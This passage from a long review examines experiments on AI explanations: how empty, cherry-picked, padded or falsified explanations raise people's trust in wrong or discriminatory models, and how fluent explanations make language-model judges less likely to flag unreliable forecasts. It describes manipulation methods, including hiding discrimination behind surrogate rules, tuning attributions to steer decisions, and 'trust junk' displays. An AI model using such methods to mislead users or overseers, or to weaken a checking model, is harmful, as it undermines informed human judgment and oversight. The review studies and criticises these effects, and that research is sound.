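Bansal and colleagues also tried explanations that gave evidence for the AI's second choice whenever it was unsure of its first. People became less likely to agree with the AI's uncertain answers, but no more accurate overall. On beer reviews, 53% of people found explanations by an expert useful, compared with 38% for the AI's own. The expert explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

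Medical training doesn't seem to solve the problem. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2023) had 457 hospital clinicians diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from case descriptions. Working alone, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. An ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations that marked the parts of a chest X-ray that had influenced the model. Deliberately biased models, including one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them. That difference could easily be chance, so the explanations did not reliably expose the bias, but they didn't make it more harmful.

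### Outputs that are hard to check

People who can't judge an output have more reason to rely on the explanation. In *Explaining the Unexplainable*, Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024) asked 162 people to predict strokes, next-day rain and whether water was safe to drink, with help from a system that made random predictions and was right half the time. One group also saw explanations, for instance that 86% of people with similar values were at low risk of a stroke.

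The figures in these explanations were real, but the explanations left out how many similar cases there were. They also presented the figures as the reason for the prediction, although the system had not used them to make it. If fewer than 60% of similar cases supported the prediction, the program replaced the percentage, which might not have persuaded anyone, with a list of facts that would supposedly have changed the prediction.

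Participants who initially disagreed with the system were more likely to switch to its answer if they saw an explanation. Their odds of switching were 2.2 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.04 to 4.56, so the true effect could be negligible or large. Among people with no confidence in their own answer, an estimated 87% switched with an explanation, compared with about 71% without one. People who saw explanations also reported more trust in the system, but the extra trust was unwarranted because the system was no better than a coin toss. The experiment can't separate the effect of having any explanation from the effect of picking the more persuasive form.

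### How much people read

Someone who doesn't read an explanation can't use it to find an error. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted whether university students would drop out. They made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the explanation. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of the people tested didn't follow it.

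That figure probably exaggerates how careless people are. The hidden instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, and people generally took about twice as long when the AI disagreed with them. Quick decisions were also no less accurate than slow ones.

When the AI disagreed with participants, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. They ended with 72.3% of answers correct, up from 65.5% before they saw the AI's suggestions. The AI alone was right on 73%, so they could have done as well by accepting everything it suggested.

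The form of an explanation may matter more than its content. Spillner and colleagues used colored highlights, a bar chart or a paragraph of text to present the same type of information, the importance of each fact about the student. Compared with no explanation, the odds of switching to the AI's answer were 4.9 times as high with the chart and 6.5 times as high with the text, while highlights had no clear effect. People without experience of AI who saw the text switched to wrong suggestions almost as often as to right ones (73% and 77%). But the researchers tested the chart and the text in a second round, with a different AI model, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

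### Two studies from 2026

Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, expected explanations to expose errors but found signs of the opposite. They had 218 people rate six job applicants with the help of an algorithm's suitability scores. Three of the six scores were 40 points too low. Half the participants also saw a chart of how five qualifications had affected each score. The charts for the wrong scores were wrong too, and anyone who compared them with the CVs on the same page could have noticed, for example, that one showed fluent English lowering an applicant's score. But participants who saw the charts gave ratings closer to the wrong scores than those who did not. The charts made little difference when the scores were accurate.

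The effect was modest, with a correlation of -0.17 between seeing a chart and distance from the wrong score. Hunsicker and colleagues found it in an exploratory analysis, which they ran after their main prediction about explanations had failed. Participants partly noticed the errors, since their ratings differed from the wrong scores by 27 points on average and from the accurate ones by 15. The charts made people feel they understood the algorithm better, but did not change how much they said they trusted it.

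Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling the hidden layer* that explanations can make people both more and less likely to follow an AI's wrong advice. Their 200 participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, saw an AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. The researchers had altered the data so that the AI was right only half the time. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and both attitudes were associated with more switches from a right answer to a wrong one. But among people with similar attitudes, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer such switches.

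This could explain why explanations help in some experiments and hurt in others, but the evidence for it is weak. Matschak and colleagues assigned the explanations at random, but they measured attitudes in a questionnaire after the task. Some participants might have reported trusting the AI because they had often followed it. The simple correlation between seeing explanations and switching to wrong answers was only 0.105, which could be chance in a sample of 200. The link with responsibility is a little more convincing, because Skitka found a similar one among the students with the cockpit aid.

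### The cost of checking

In some experiments, though, explanations have reduced over-reliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the mazes were hard but not when they were easy. Vasconcelos and colleagues think people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain by catching an error. Sadeghi and colleagues summarize this account as saying that people over-rely on AI when using the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, and neither is trivial.

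Suppose a maze has two possible exits, and a person earns 10 cents for choosing the right one. The AI is right 70% of the time. Solving the maze or following written directions through it takes effort that the person would pay 5 cents to avoid. Glancing at a route drawn on the maze takes effort they would pay only 1 cent to avoid. Suppose also that checking the written directions or the drawn route always reveals an error. The table shows the person's average earnings minus effort, in cents, including when the AI is more accurate or the prize is larger.

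| | Prize 10, AI right 70% | Prize 10, AI right 95% | Prize 20, AI right 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the AI's answer unchecked | 7 | 9.5 | 14 |
| Solve the maze alone | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Check written directions | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Check a drawn route | 9 | 9 | 19 |

In the first column, a person with no explanation does best by accepting every answer, including the wrong ones. Written directions don't change this, because checking them takes too much effort. A drawn route makes checking worthwhile, and over-reliance falls to zero. If the AI is right 95% of the time, even the drawn route isn't worth checking. If the prize doubles, the person does the work with or without an explanation.

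This account fits several of the results. Checking an argument about a law school question takes nearly as much thought as answering the question, and hardly anyone in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues checked the arguments. The participants in Spillner and colleagues spent the least time on explanations when the AI agreed with them, when they could expect to learn the least. In one of the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, money reduced the number of questions on which people consulted the AI from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six, and made people with access to the AI more accurate.

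*In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, argues that an explanation helps only if it lets a person verify the AI's answer. A route drawn through a maze does this, because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. A list of important factors shows what influenced the AI, but usually not whether its answer was right. A recruiter can confirm that an applicant has an eighteen-month gap in employment, but can't tell from a score breakdown whether the gap predicts poor work. For many predictions, such as whether it will rain tomorrow, probably no explanation could let a person verify the answer in time.

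The effort of checking explanations accounts for why they often fail to help, but not for why they sometimes do harm. Someone who finds an explanation too hard to check should ignore it, and would then accept wrong answers as often as someone who had no explanation. Yet in Sadeghi and colleagues' study, participants followed the random system more often when it gave explanations. In Hunsicker and colleagues' study, participants could easily have checked the charts against the CVs, but they stayed closer to the wrong scores. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that people may take the mere presence of an explanation as evidence that a system is trustworthy. If so, an explanation could make people rely on a system more even if they never examine its content.

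### Averages and chosen explanations

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to performance.

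In *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, Zahra Atf and Peter Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. More trust without better performance is what one would expect if explanations often produced unwarranted trust. But the two analyses cover different studies and measure different things, so they can't establish that the same explanations raised trust without improving performance.

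Neither average is a good guide to explanations that a provider has picked for their effect, because the researchers mostly used a standard method or wrote explanations they hoped would be useful. Suppose a company writes five accurate explanations, which change the share of wrong outputs that people accept by -8, -4, 0, 4 and 8 percentage points. A researcher who tests all five will report an average effect of zero. If the company wants compliance, it can run the same test and use only the last explanation, which will raise the share of wrong outputs its customers accept by 8 points.

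Published results vary partly by chance and partly because experiments differ in their tasks and participants, so the spread between them is a poor measure of what a company could gain by testing several explanations and keeping the one that scores highest. That company will partly be selecting for luck, and may get a smaller effect than its test suggested. To measure the gain, an experimenter has to select explanations as a provider would, then compare them with ordinary explanations of the same outputs on a new group of people.

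## Experiments with explanations that carry no information

If the presence of an explanation can win trust, an explanation with no content should work about as well as a real one. Psychologists tested a version of this idea in the 1970s, using requests between strangers. Researchers have since tested it with AI systems by giving people placebic explanations, which are phrased like reasons but contain no information.

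### The copying machine

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) describes an experiment in a university library in New York. An experimenter approached 120 people about to use the copying machine and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request, "May I use the xerox machine?" For others, the experimenter added a real reason, "because I'm in a rush". The rest heard "because I have to make copies", which adds no information, since that is what the machine is for.

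The experimenter had either 5 or 20 pages. The favour counted as small if the other person had more pages than the experimenter, and as large if they had fewer. The table shows how many people agreed.

| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large favour | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

For a small favour, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. For a large favour, people given the empty reason agreed exactly as often as people given no reason. The real reason still seemed to help, although that difference could be due to chance.

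Langer and colleagues think that people handle small requests by following a script. Someone who asks a favour and gives a reason usually deserves a yes, so people agree when they hear something phrased as a reason, without considering its content. Langer and colleagues call this mindlessness. When agreeing would take more effort, people pay attention, and an empty reason no longer makes them more likely to agree.

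Most explanations of AI are written, and the evidence about writing is weaker. Langer and colleagues also mailed a pointless questionnaire to 78 people, with a cover letter in either a familiar or an unusual form. The familiar form made doctors more likely to return it (55% against 32%), but made people picked at random from the telephone directory less likely to (20% against 37%). Langer and colleagues suggest that the two groups were used to different kinds of letters, but that kind of account could fit almost any result.

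Popular versions of the copying-machine story tend to leave out the large favours. Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, criticizes a business book and a news report that treat "because" as a magic word. Across all 120 people, 37.5% agreed when given no reason, 50% when given an empty one and 62.5% when given a real one. The 12.5-point difference between no reason and an empty one has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could easily be chance. In the famous result for small favours, 14 of 15 people agreed when they heard an empty reason and 9 of 15 when they heard none, a difference of five people.

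The finding that an empty reason doesn't help with large favours is just as uncertain. With 25 people in each group, the difference of zero has a margin of error of about 24 percentage points either way. Gelman estimates that the empty reason helped by 33 percentage points more for small favours than for large ones, but with a standard error of 19, so that contrast is uncertain too.

*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1984) reports further experiments at copying machines that did not replicate the result. People agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they must have been listening. According to Gelman, Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. A selfish reason may also annoy people in a way that an empty one doesn't.

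*Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use* (Heino, Knittle and colleagues, 2018) identifies only one published direct replication, by Key and colleagues, which supported the original. Compared with no reason, the empty reason raised compliance by 0.67 standard deviations and the real one by 0.69, though Key and colleagues had to exclude 34 of their 163 participants. Looser replications found smaller effects. In one, reasons raised compliance slightly more for requests that people saw as large, the reverse of the original pattern.

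Heino and colleagues then ran their own trial with 280 Finnish students, who received daily text messages reminding them to wear an activity monitor. Half the students got messages that began with a reason, such as "Because your participation is precious". They wore the monitor for a median of 4,808 minutes, compared with 4,909 for students whose messages gave no reason. But the students had already agreed to wear it, and some may not have read the messages. An empty reason probably helps with small requests made in person, but nobody knows by how much.

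### A diet app

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) ran the first test with software, reported in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They asked 30 people to use a diet app to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and ten read how the app calculated calorie needs and how certain each recommendation was.

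Placebic and real explanations had similar effects. Only 2 of the 10 people who saw no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with 9 who saw placebic explanations and all 10 who saw real ones. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, but 4 people in each of the other groups did.

Two groups of ten can give similar results even when the explanations differ a good deal in their effects. If 4 people in 10 choose the salad in both groups, the margin of error on the difference is about 43 percentage points either way, so real explanations might have been far more persuasive than placebic ones, or far less. Narrowing the margin to 10 points would take about 185 people in each group. The trust ratings are slight evidence of a difference, since six people strongly agreed with the statement after real explanations and three after placebic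 ones. Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests because the groups were so small, and they say only that placebic explanations may produce similar trust.

Another problem with the salad result is that people without explanations never saw the promise in the placebic message. The message at that point said that the recommendation would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. The promise of the best result carries information even though the reason for it doesn't. Three people in the placebic group who refused the salad said they knew that the algorithm promised a better result with it. The promise alone might have persuaded the four who accepted. A cleaner test would show everyone the promise and vary only the reason.

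Eiband and colleagues also propose using placebic explanations as a control, much as a drug trial uses a sugar pill. When an experiment compares a real explanation only with no explanation, researchers can't tell whether people responded to the content or just to being given a reason. Most experiments on ordinary explanations have this weakness, including the one in which Sadeghi and colleagues found that explanations made people follow a system that guessed at random.

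### Satisfaction without learning

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) used this control with 189 people and tested what they had learned. Participants chose the ages at which imaginary people should start drawing Social Security, the US state pension. Someone who starts later gets larger monthly payments for fewer years, so the best age depends on how long the person will live. For couples, it can also depend on the partner's benefits.

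In a practice round of ten scenarios, everyone chose the ages and then saw the best ones. A third of the participants saw nothing more, while the rest also got an explanation from an AI agent. A placebic explanation might be "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run", which only repeats the answer. In the useful version, the agent explained that this person had a long lifespan and should file later to get larger monthly payments. Everyone then took a test of ten new scenarios without explanations, with a bonus for accuracy.

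On the test, people who had seen useful explanations were off by an average of 2.52 years per choice, compared with 2.87 years for those who had seen no explanations and 3.05 for those who had seen placebic ones. The table shows which differences were statistically significant.

| | Average error | Bonus earned |
|---|---|---|
| Useful against placebic | Significant (p = 0.003) | Significant (p = 0.008) |
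| Useful against none | Not significant (p = 0.073) | Significant (p = 0.036) |
| Placebic against none | Not significant (p = 0.47) | Not significant (p = 0.85) |

Useful explanations clearly beat placebic ones, but their advantage over no explanation is less certain. The two measures can disagree because a choice earned no bonus once it was four years off, so larger mistakes did not reduce the bonus further. Shymanski and colleagues also conclude that placebic explanations were equivalent to no explanation, because a statistical test put the difference in average error below half a year. The half-year threshold is loose, since even useful explanations beat no explanation by only 0.35 years.

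Yet people were about equally satisfied with the agent whether its explanations were placebic or useful. Their average ratings on a seven-point scale differed by less than half a point, according to an equivalence test that was only just significant (p = 0.048). Satisfaction also had almost no correlation with a person's test results (r = -0.07). A company that surveyed its users' satisfaction would therefore learn little about whether its explanations had taught them anything.

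The satisfaction rating was an imprecise measure, however, because it averaged three statements, two of which were about enjoying the agent or working with it. When Shymanski and colleagues asked how much the explanations had helped, the useful explanations scored somewhat higher. That difference could be due to chance, but the data couldn't show that the scores were equal either.

The group without explanations did not rate the agent, so the experiment can't show that an empty explanation satisfies people more than no explanation. All three groups rated the practice round, where placebic explanations had no significant advantage over no explanation, although Shymanski and colleagues had predicted a similar advantage. The experiment also did not measure over-reliance, because participants always saw the correct answers.

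### Explanations written for another case

Language models now often evaluate the output of other AI systems, so the reader of an explanation may be a machine. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested how explanations affect such judges. A forecasting program predicted a French household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, two older language models, turned the SHAP attributions for each forecast into a short plain-language explanation. The same models then judged how far off each forecast was, choosing among four ranges of error, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

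In one experiment, judges made some judgements with no explanation, some with the explanation for that week, and some with an explanation written for a different week. They always had the underlying data and attributions. They were right 45.0% of the time without an explanation, 47.9% with the matching one and 45.8% with the mismatched one, and chance could explain these differences. Their average confidence was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the matching one and 3.90 with the mismatched one.

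Lukassen and colleagues conclude that adding text raised confidence and that its content made little difference, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. Both increases were small, and the one for mismatched explanations just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). In another of their experiments, adding an explanation to the same data did not significantly raise confidence.

The mismatched explanations weren't completely empty either. The prompt asked the models to describe how confident a reader could be in the forecast, and one sample explanation says the reader can "reasonably trust the prediction". Reassurance like this fits any week, so it could raise a judge's confidence even when the rest of the explanation is about the wrong week.

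A further experiment found a larger effect. Lukassen and colleagues replaced the household's recent consumption with extreme values, very low in winter and very high in summer, which made the forecasts unreliable. The language models' explanations were faithful, since they described how the program had used the false figures, but they treated the figures as sensible and didn't mention that they were strange. Judges who saw no explanation recognized 30% of the unreliable forecasts, while those who saw one recognized 15%.

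Lukassen and colleagues interpret this as a reduced ability to detect unreliable forecasts. But the judges also wrongly flagged fewer normal forecasts, 5% without an explanation and 1.7% with one. The explanations seem to have made them more reluctant to flag any forecast, without clearly making them worse at telling unreliable forecasts from normal ones.

That reluctance would still matter to a company that uses one model to check another, if most outputs are sound and a missed failure could do serious harm. Giving the checker a fluent explanation could halve the number of failures it catches. Lukassen and colleagues suggest displaying a separate warning about unusual inputs before the explanation. Newer models may be better at noticing strange figures. The judges in this experiment were also reading text that they or the other judge had written, which may have made them less critical.

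The judges were language models, so their confidence ratings don't measure human confidence, even though the prompt told them they had a limited background in statistics. Lukassen and colleagues think the effects could be larger in people, who may be more easily swayed by fluent text, but they did not test this.

### When baseless explanations don't persuade

People do not always follow an AI more when it gives a reason. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) had 80 people guess whether old Eurovision Song Contest entries had come first or last. Participants then saw predictions from a supposed AI that was right half the time, and could change their answers. Half of the participants also saw "bogus explanations". To produce each one, the researchers picked a random line of the lyrics and asked ChatGPT to justify the prediction as if that line had mattered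 most. Unlike placebic explanations, these had plenty of content, but it was unrelated to how the predictions were made.

Seven of the 40 people who saw bogus explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with 10 of the 40 who saw none. Those who saw explanations also thought the AI less likely to pick the next winner. Yet they reported slightly more trust in it, with a median score of -0.22 on a scale from -2 to 2, compared with -0.55 for the others. None of these differences was statistically significant, and only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire.

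Hardly anyone switched in either group, perhaps because people trust their own judgment of music. Answering before seeing the AI's prediction probably doesn't fully explain this, because people also answered first in Spillner and colleagues' later experiment on student dropouts, but switched in 43% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. The Eurovision result may therefore have more to do with the task than with the explanations.

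Participants in the Eurovision experiment also failed to notice that the explanations were baseless. Some praised the singer's delivery, although the researchers had told participants that the AI knew only the artist, country and lyrics. No one mentioned the contradiction, and most of the 23 people who commented on the explanations found them at least somewhat plausible.

An empty reason may work better when it comes from a person, according to two experiments that Shymanski and colleagues describe. Bingjie Liu (2021) found that placebic explanations reduced uncertainty and increased trust when people believed that a human had given them, but not when they believed that a machine had. In Lee and colleagues' (2022) experiment on comment moderation, placebic explanations made human moderators seem less biased but had no such effect for AI moderators. Perhaps even an empty reason from a person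 shows some courtesy, while people assume that a program prints the same sentence for everyone. That would also explain why the empty reason worked at the copying machine, where a stranger was asking face to face.

Other results conflict with this. Shymanski and colleagues report that, in an experiment by Pias and colleagues, people agreed with an AI classifier much more often when it gave placebic explanations than when it gave none. The people who used the diet app also knew that their placebic explanations came from software. The experiments differ in their tasks and wording, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

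### Believing that an AI is helping

Thomas Kosch and colleagues studied a different placebo effect, one that doesn't require an explanation. People solved word puzzles with and without the belief that an AI was adapting the task to help them. There was no AI, but the belief led people to expect to do better. A placebic explanation, if it works, instead affects how people see an output that the system has already given them.

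To separate the two effects, an experiment must have everyone believe they are using an AI and vary only the explanation. The diet app experiment did this. In the Social Security experiment, people who got no explanations also had no AI agent, so the agent's presence could have caused any difference between them and the placebic group. But the placebic group did no better on the test, so neither the agent nor its empty explanations seem to have helped.

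### When emptiness passes unnoticed

People seem to overlook that an explanation is empty mainly when they have no use for its content. Someone who lets a stranger copy five pages has little reason to weigh the excuse. People can also say whether they liked an AI agent without using anything it taught them, which may be why a difference that appeared in the Social Security test didn't appear in the ratings. Agreeing with the output seems to have a similar effect, which may be why so many people missed the hidden instruction in the dropout experiment. Spillner and colleagues admit that they do something similar with chatbots, noticing that an answer has a source or a reasoning trace without paying much attention to the content.

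The effort of checking can explain this much, since reading closely often isn't worth it. But a careful reader also has to recognize that an explanation is empty, which is harder in an unfamiliar subject. Anyone can see that "because I have to make copies" is no reason. One of the placebic Social Security explanations was subtler. It listed each spouse's benefit, age and lifespan as factors that "work together to determine the best times to file". A newcomer could easily take this for information, although it omits how any of these factors affects the answer. The employer's letter in the hiring example, which listed four things the tool considered, has the same fault. True but irrelevant detail could make the omission even harder to notice.

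A rejected applicant has a lot at stake and might notice that such a letter explains nothing, but would still not know the real reason. A clerk who approves hundreds of the tool's scores a day is more like the person granting a small favour, because each approval takes little effort and most scores look right. None of these experiments put people in the clerk's position, where they would have to catch wrong outputs with only empty explanations to help them. Eiband and colleagues proposed testing placebic explanations in high-risk decisions, such as medical ones. If the copying-machine result holds, these explanations should work less well there.

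A provider can check its own explanations more easily by adapting the Social Security test. It would show the explanations to some users but not others, then ask both groups to predict the system's outputs in new cases without any help. If the users who read the explanations did no better, they probably learned nothing from them about how the system works, whatever they said about the explanations in a survey.

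## Experiments with true explanations that are selected, padded or timed

A provider that knows how its system works has better options than giving an empty reason. It can choose which facts to include, pad them with irrelevant ones, or control when people see them. Researchers have tested all three methods, although some of the explanations they used were not strictly true.

### Leaving race out of the explanation

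Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether people with legal training would approve a discriminatory model if its explanation left the discrimination out. The model predicted which defendants would flee or commit another crime if released on bail. Its data covered about 32,000 defendants in US state courts between 1990 and 2009.

The 47 participants were law students who knew at least something about bail decisions. They first marked which of 37 facts about defendants a model should use or avoid. Race and gender topped the list to avoid, and earlier jail terms and missed court dates topped the list to use. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender but ignored both jail terms and missed court dates.

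They also produced three explanations of the model, each a surrogate made of simple if-then rules. Forty-one of the students saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Agreement with the model's predictions | Students who would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
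| Rules with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these four facts | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so the difference between 70% and 88% means little. But the gap between explanations with race and gender and those without them is much too large to be due to chance. All three explanations matched the model's predictions almost perfectly, so a provider could have raised approval from 10% to 88% by choosing among them.

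Rules that never mention race can match the predictions of a model that uses it, because race is correlated with other facts. Suppose a model labels all 50 defendants of one race as risky and all 50 of another as safe. If 49 defendants in the first group have missed a court date, and only 1 in the second has, the rule "risky if they have missed a court date" agrees with the model on 98 of the 100 defendants. The other two are the defendants for whom race made the difference, and the rule's low error rate hides this from the reader. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can mislead in this way even if it agrees with the model every time, because when two facts always go together, a rule based on either one gives the same predictions.

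The explanation that received 88% approval summarized the model's predictions almost accurately but misstated how the model made them, because the model did not use jail terms or missed court dates. It is closer to the fairwashing lender's surrogate than to the employer's letter that truthfully mentioned short experience. Although the researchers warned the students that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, most of those who saw rules without race or gender trusted the model.

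The students had also just told the researchers which facts they wanted a model to use, and that may have made them look for those facts in the explanation. The researchers recorded only what the students said they would do, and didn't measure whether they would have followed the model's advice about a particular defendant.

Six other students could ask the explanation software their own questions, such as how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. The sample is too small to establish much, but the result makes sense because a provider has less control over an explanation when the reader chooses the question.

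### Explanations fitted to their readers

Lakkaraju and Bastani asked people what they wanted to see and then supplied it. Li and Yin (2024) automated this in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* by training a small neural network to predict how people would react to an explanation.

They first collected decisions from 272 people, each of whom worked on one of four tasks. The tasks were to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a passage was biased, or whether a passage was toxic. For each case, participants saw an AI's prediction and a feature attribution from LIME or SHAP, and the researchers sometimes altered the attribution at random. The AI's accuracy ranged from 62% (on reoffending) to 86% (on toxicity). The network was trained on these responses to predict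 a person's decision from the case, the AI's prediction and the explanation. The network's predictions were right 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the task.

Li and Yin then picked the decision they wanted a person to make, started with random importance scores, and adjusted the scores step by step until the network predicted that decision. The procedure penalized scores that, on balance, pointed away from the AI's prediction, so that the explanation would seem to support that prediction. It did not need access to the AI itself.

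Almost 1,200 more people then saw either ordinary explanations or altered ones. In the harmful version, Li and Yin tried to get people to judge men as high earners and women as low earners, and to expect Black defendants, but not white ones, to reoffend. They also tried to get people to see bias in Democratic-leaning text but not Republican-leaning text, and toxicity in attacks on white people but not Black people.

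The altered explanations made people's decisions less fair on some measures. On income and reoffending, they widened the gap between groups in false positives, such as the share of defendants wrongly expected to reoffend. On biased text, they widened the gap in false negatives, which were biased passages that people judged to be unbiased. On toxic text, the evidence was only suggestive (p < 0.1). Three of the eight comparisons (four tasks, two kinds of error) gave clear results, which is more than chance would normally produce. Everyone saw the same AI predictions, so the difference came from the explanations.

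Most participants seem not to have noticed anything wrong. Li and Yin did not ask them directly, but the altered explanations scored about as well as the ordinary ones when participants rated them for qualities such as transparency, usefulness and ease of understanding. An appendix reports one exception: people judging toxic text trusted the AI significantly less with the altered explanations than with those from LIME.

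The same method could also help people. Li and Yin estimated the best decision in each case by combining the AI's prediction with a simulation of what an unaided person would decide, and altered the explanations to steer people towards it. This significantly improved accuracy on three of the four tasks, but not on toxicity, where people were already right more than 80% of the time. The target decisions were only slightly more accurate than the AI's own. On biased text, for example, the target decisions were right 81% of the time, compared with 80% for the AI and 55% for people alone. The explanations may therefore have worked mainly by persuading people to follow the AI.

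The explanations in this experiment were further from the truth than those in the bail experiment. The importance scores did not come from the AI, and Li and Yin call the explanations "falsified". Afterwards they told participants that the explanations had not accurately represented the AI's reasons. The results show what a provider could achieve by inventing explanations, which is probably more than it could achieve by choosing among true ones.

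A provider could easily make the method look honest, however, by using only real attributions. LIME, SHAP and other methods often disagree about the same prediction, so a network like this one could pick whichever attribution is most persuasive for each case. Li and Yin mention an experiment by Vivian Lai and colleagues that suggests this could work. People agreed with an AI more often when its explanations matched their own reasons for a decision. Someone who saw only the chosen attributions could not establish how the provider had chosen them, for the reasons that Hinns and colleagues proved for counterfactuals.

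### Padding with irrelevant facts

Wall and colleagues use the term "trust junk" for displays that increase trust without any meaningful connection to the model or its data. They argued that such displays could work but did not test them. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested them in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, using only correct facts.

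One study used records of 20,000 people who took the US bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers, between 1991 and 1997. Its model predicts that every Black man will fail and that everyone else will pass. Predicting a pass for everybody would be right 94.8% of the time. The model is right 93.7% of the time, which sounds impressive but means about 11 more mistakes per 1,000 candidates. Since predicting that Black men would fail lowered the accuracy, most of the Black men in the records must have passed.

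Correll and colleagues made this model look better with four techniques:

- **Burying in details.** They gave far more information than a pass-or-fail prediction needs, in order to overwhelm the reader.
- **Appeals to authority.** They named the prestigious university where computer scientists had developed the model, stated the size of the dataset and the accuracy, and called the model an "AI system". They did not mention the 94.8% that would have put the accuracy in perspective.
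- **Cherry-picking.** They left out statistics that would have revealed the model's use of race and gender. They also displayed the three past candidates most similar to the current one, with their real exam results instead of the model's predictions. A reader could then see similar Black men who had passed, without learning that the model would have failed them all.
- **Encouraging folk algorithms.** A folk algorithm is a user's own mistaken theory of how a system works. The display included grades, test scores and other facts that the model ignored, and marked where the candidate stood on each. This invited readers to suppose that a low score had caused a prediction of failure.

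The participants, recruited online, each reviewed eight candidates and judged whether they would pass. Three groups received different amounts of information. The trust score is the sum of several ratings. The last column shows how strongly participants agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that the model was fair with respect to race.

| Condition | People | What they saw | Trust | Racial fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
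| Baseline | 28 | Who built the model, the candidate's profile and the prediction | 16.8 | 3.9 |
| Model | 27 | The same, plus accuracy statistics | 20.1 | 4.8 |
| Everything | 28 | All of this, plus charts of the candidate's scores and the three similar candidates | 25.3 | 4.8 |

People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. Their over-reliance was 89.3%, compared with 75.3%. They trusted the model significantly more than the baseline group and were more satisfied with the explanation than both other groups. The accuracy statistics alone had no clear effect on trust, since the middle group did not differ significantly from either of the others.

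The results on fairness are less clear. People who saw more information gave slightly higher average ratings for fairness between men and women, general lack of bias, and ethics, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Ratings of racial fairness did differ significantly (p = 0.035), but one such result among four questions is weak evidence, and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

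Written comments suggest that the padding distracted people from the discrimination. In the baseline group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, and 8 said that important information was missing. Both kinds of comment were less common in the groups shown more information. Nobody worked out that the model used only race and gender, and one participant called the model fair because "it has no racial or gender bias".

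With 28 people in each group, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more. The non-significant results on the three fairness questions therefore don't show that padding has no effect on judgments of fairness. A small experiment that finds a significant effect is also likely to overestimate it, so the true increase in over-reliance may be less than 14 percentage points.

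A more serious problem is that no group saw a useful explanation, such as a statement that the model used only race and gender, or a chart of how much each fact mattered. Without such a group, it isn't possible to tell whether irrelevant information in particular raised trust or any additional information would have done so. The experiment also can't separate the effects of the four techniques. The group that saw everything got the charts and the similar candidates together, and the similar candidates were meant both to add detail and to hide the model's predictions, so part of the effect of "padding" may be due to selection.

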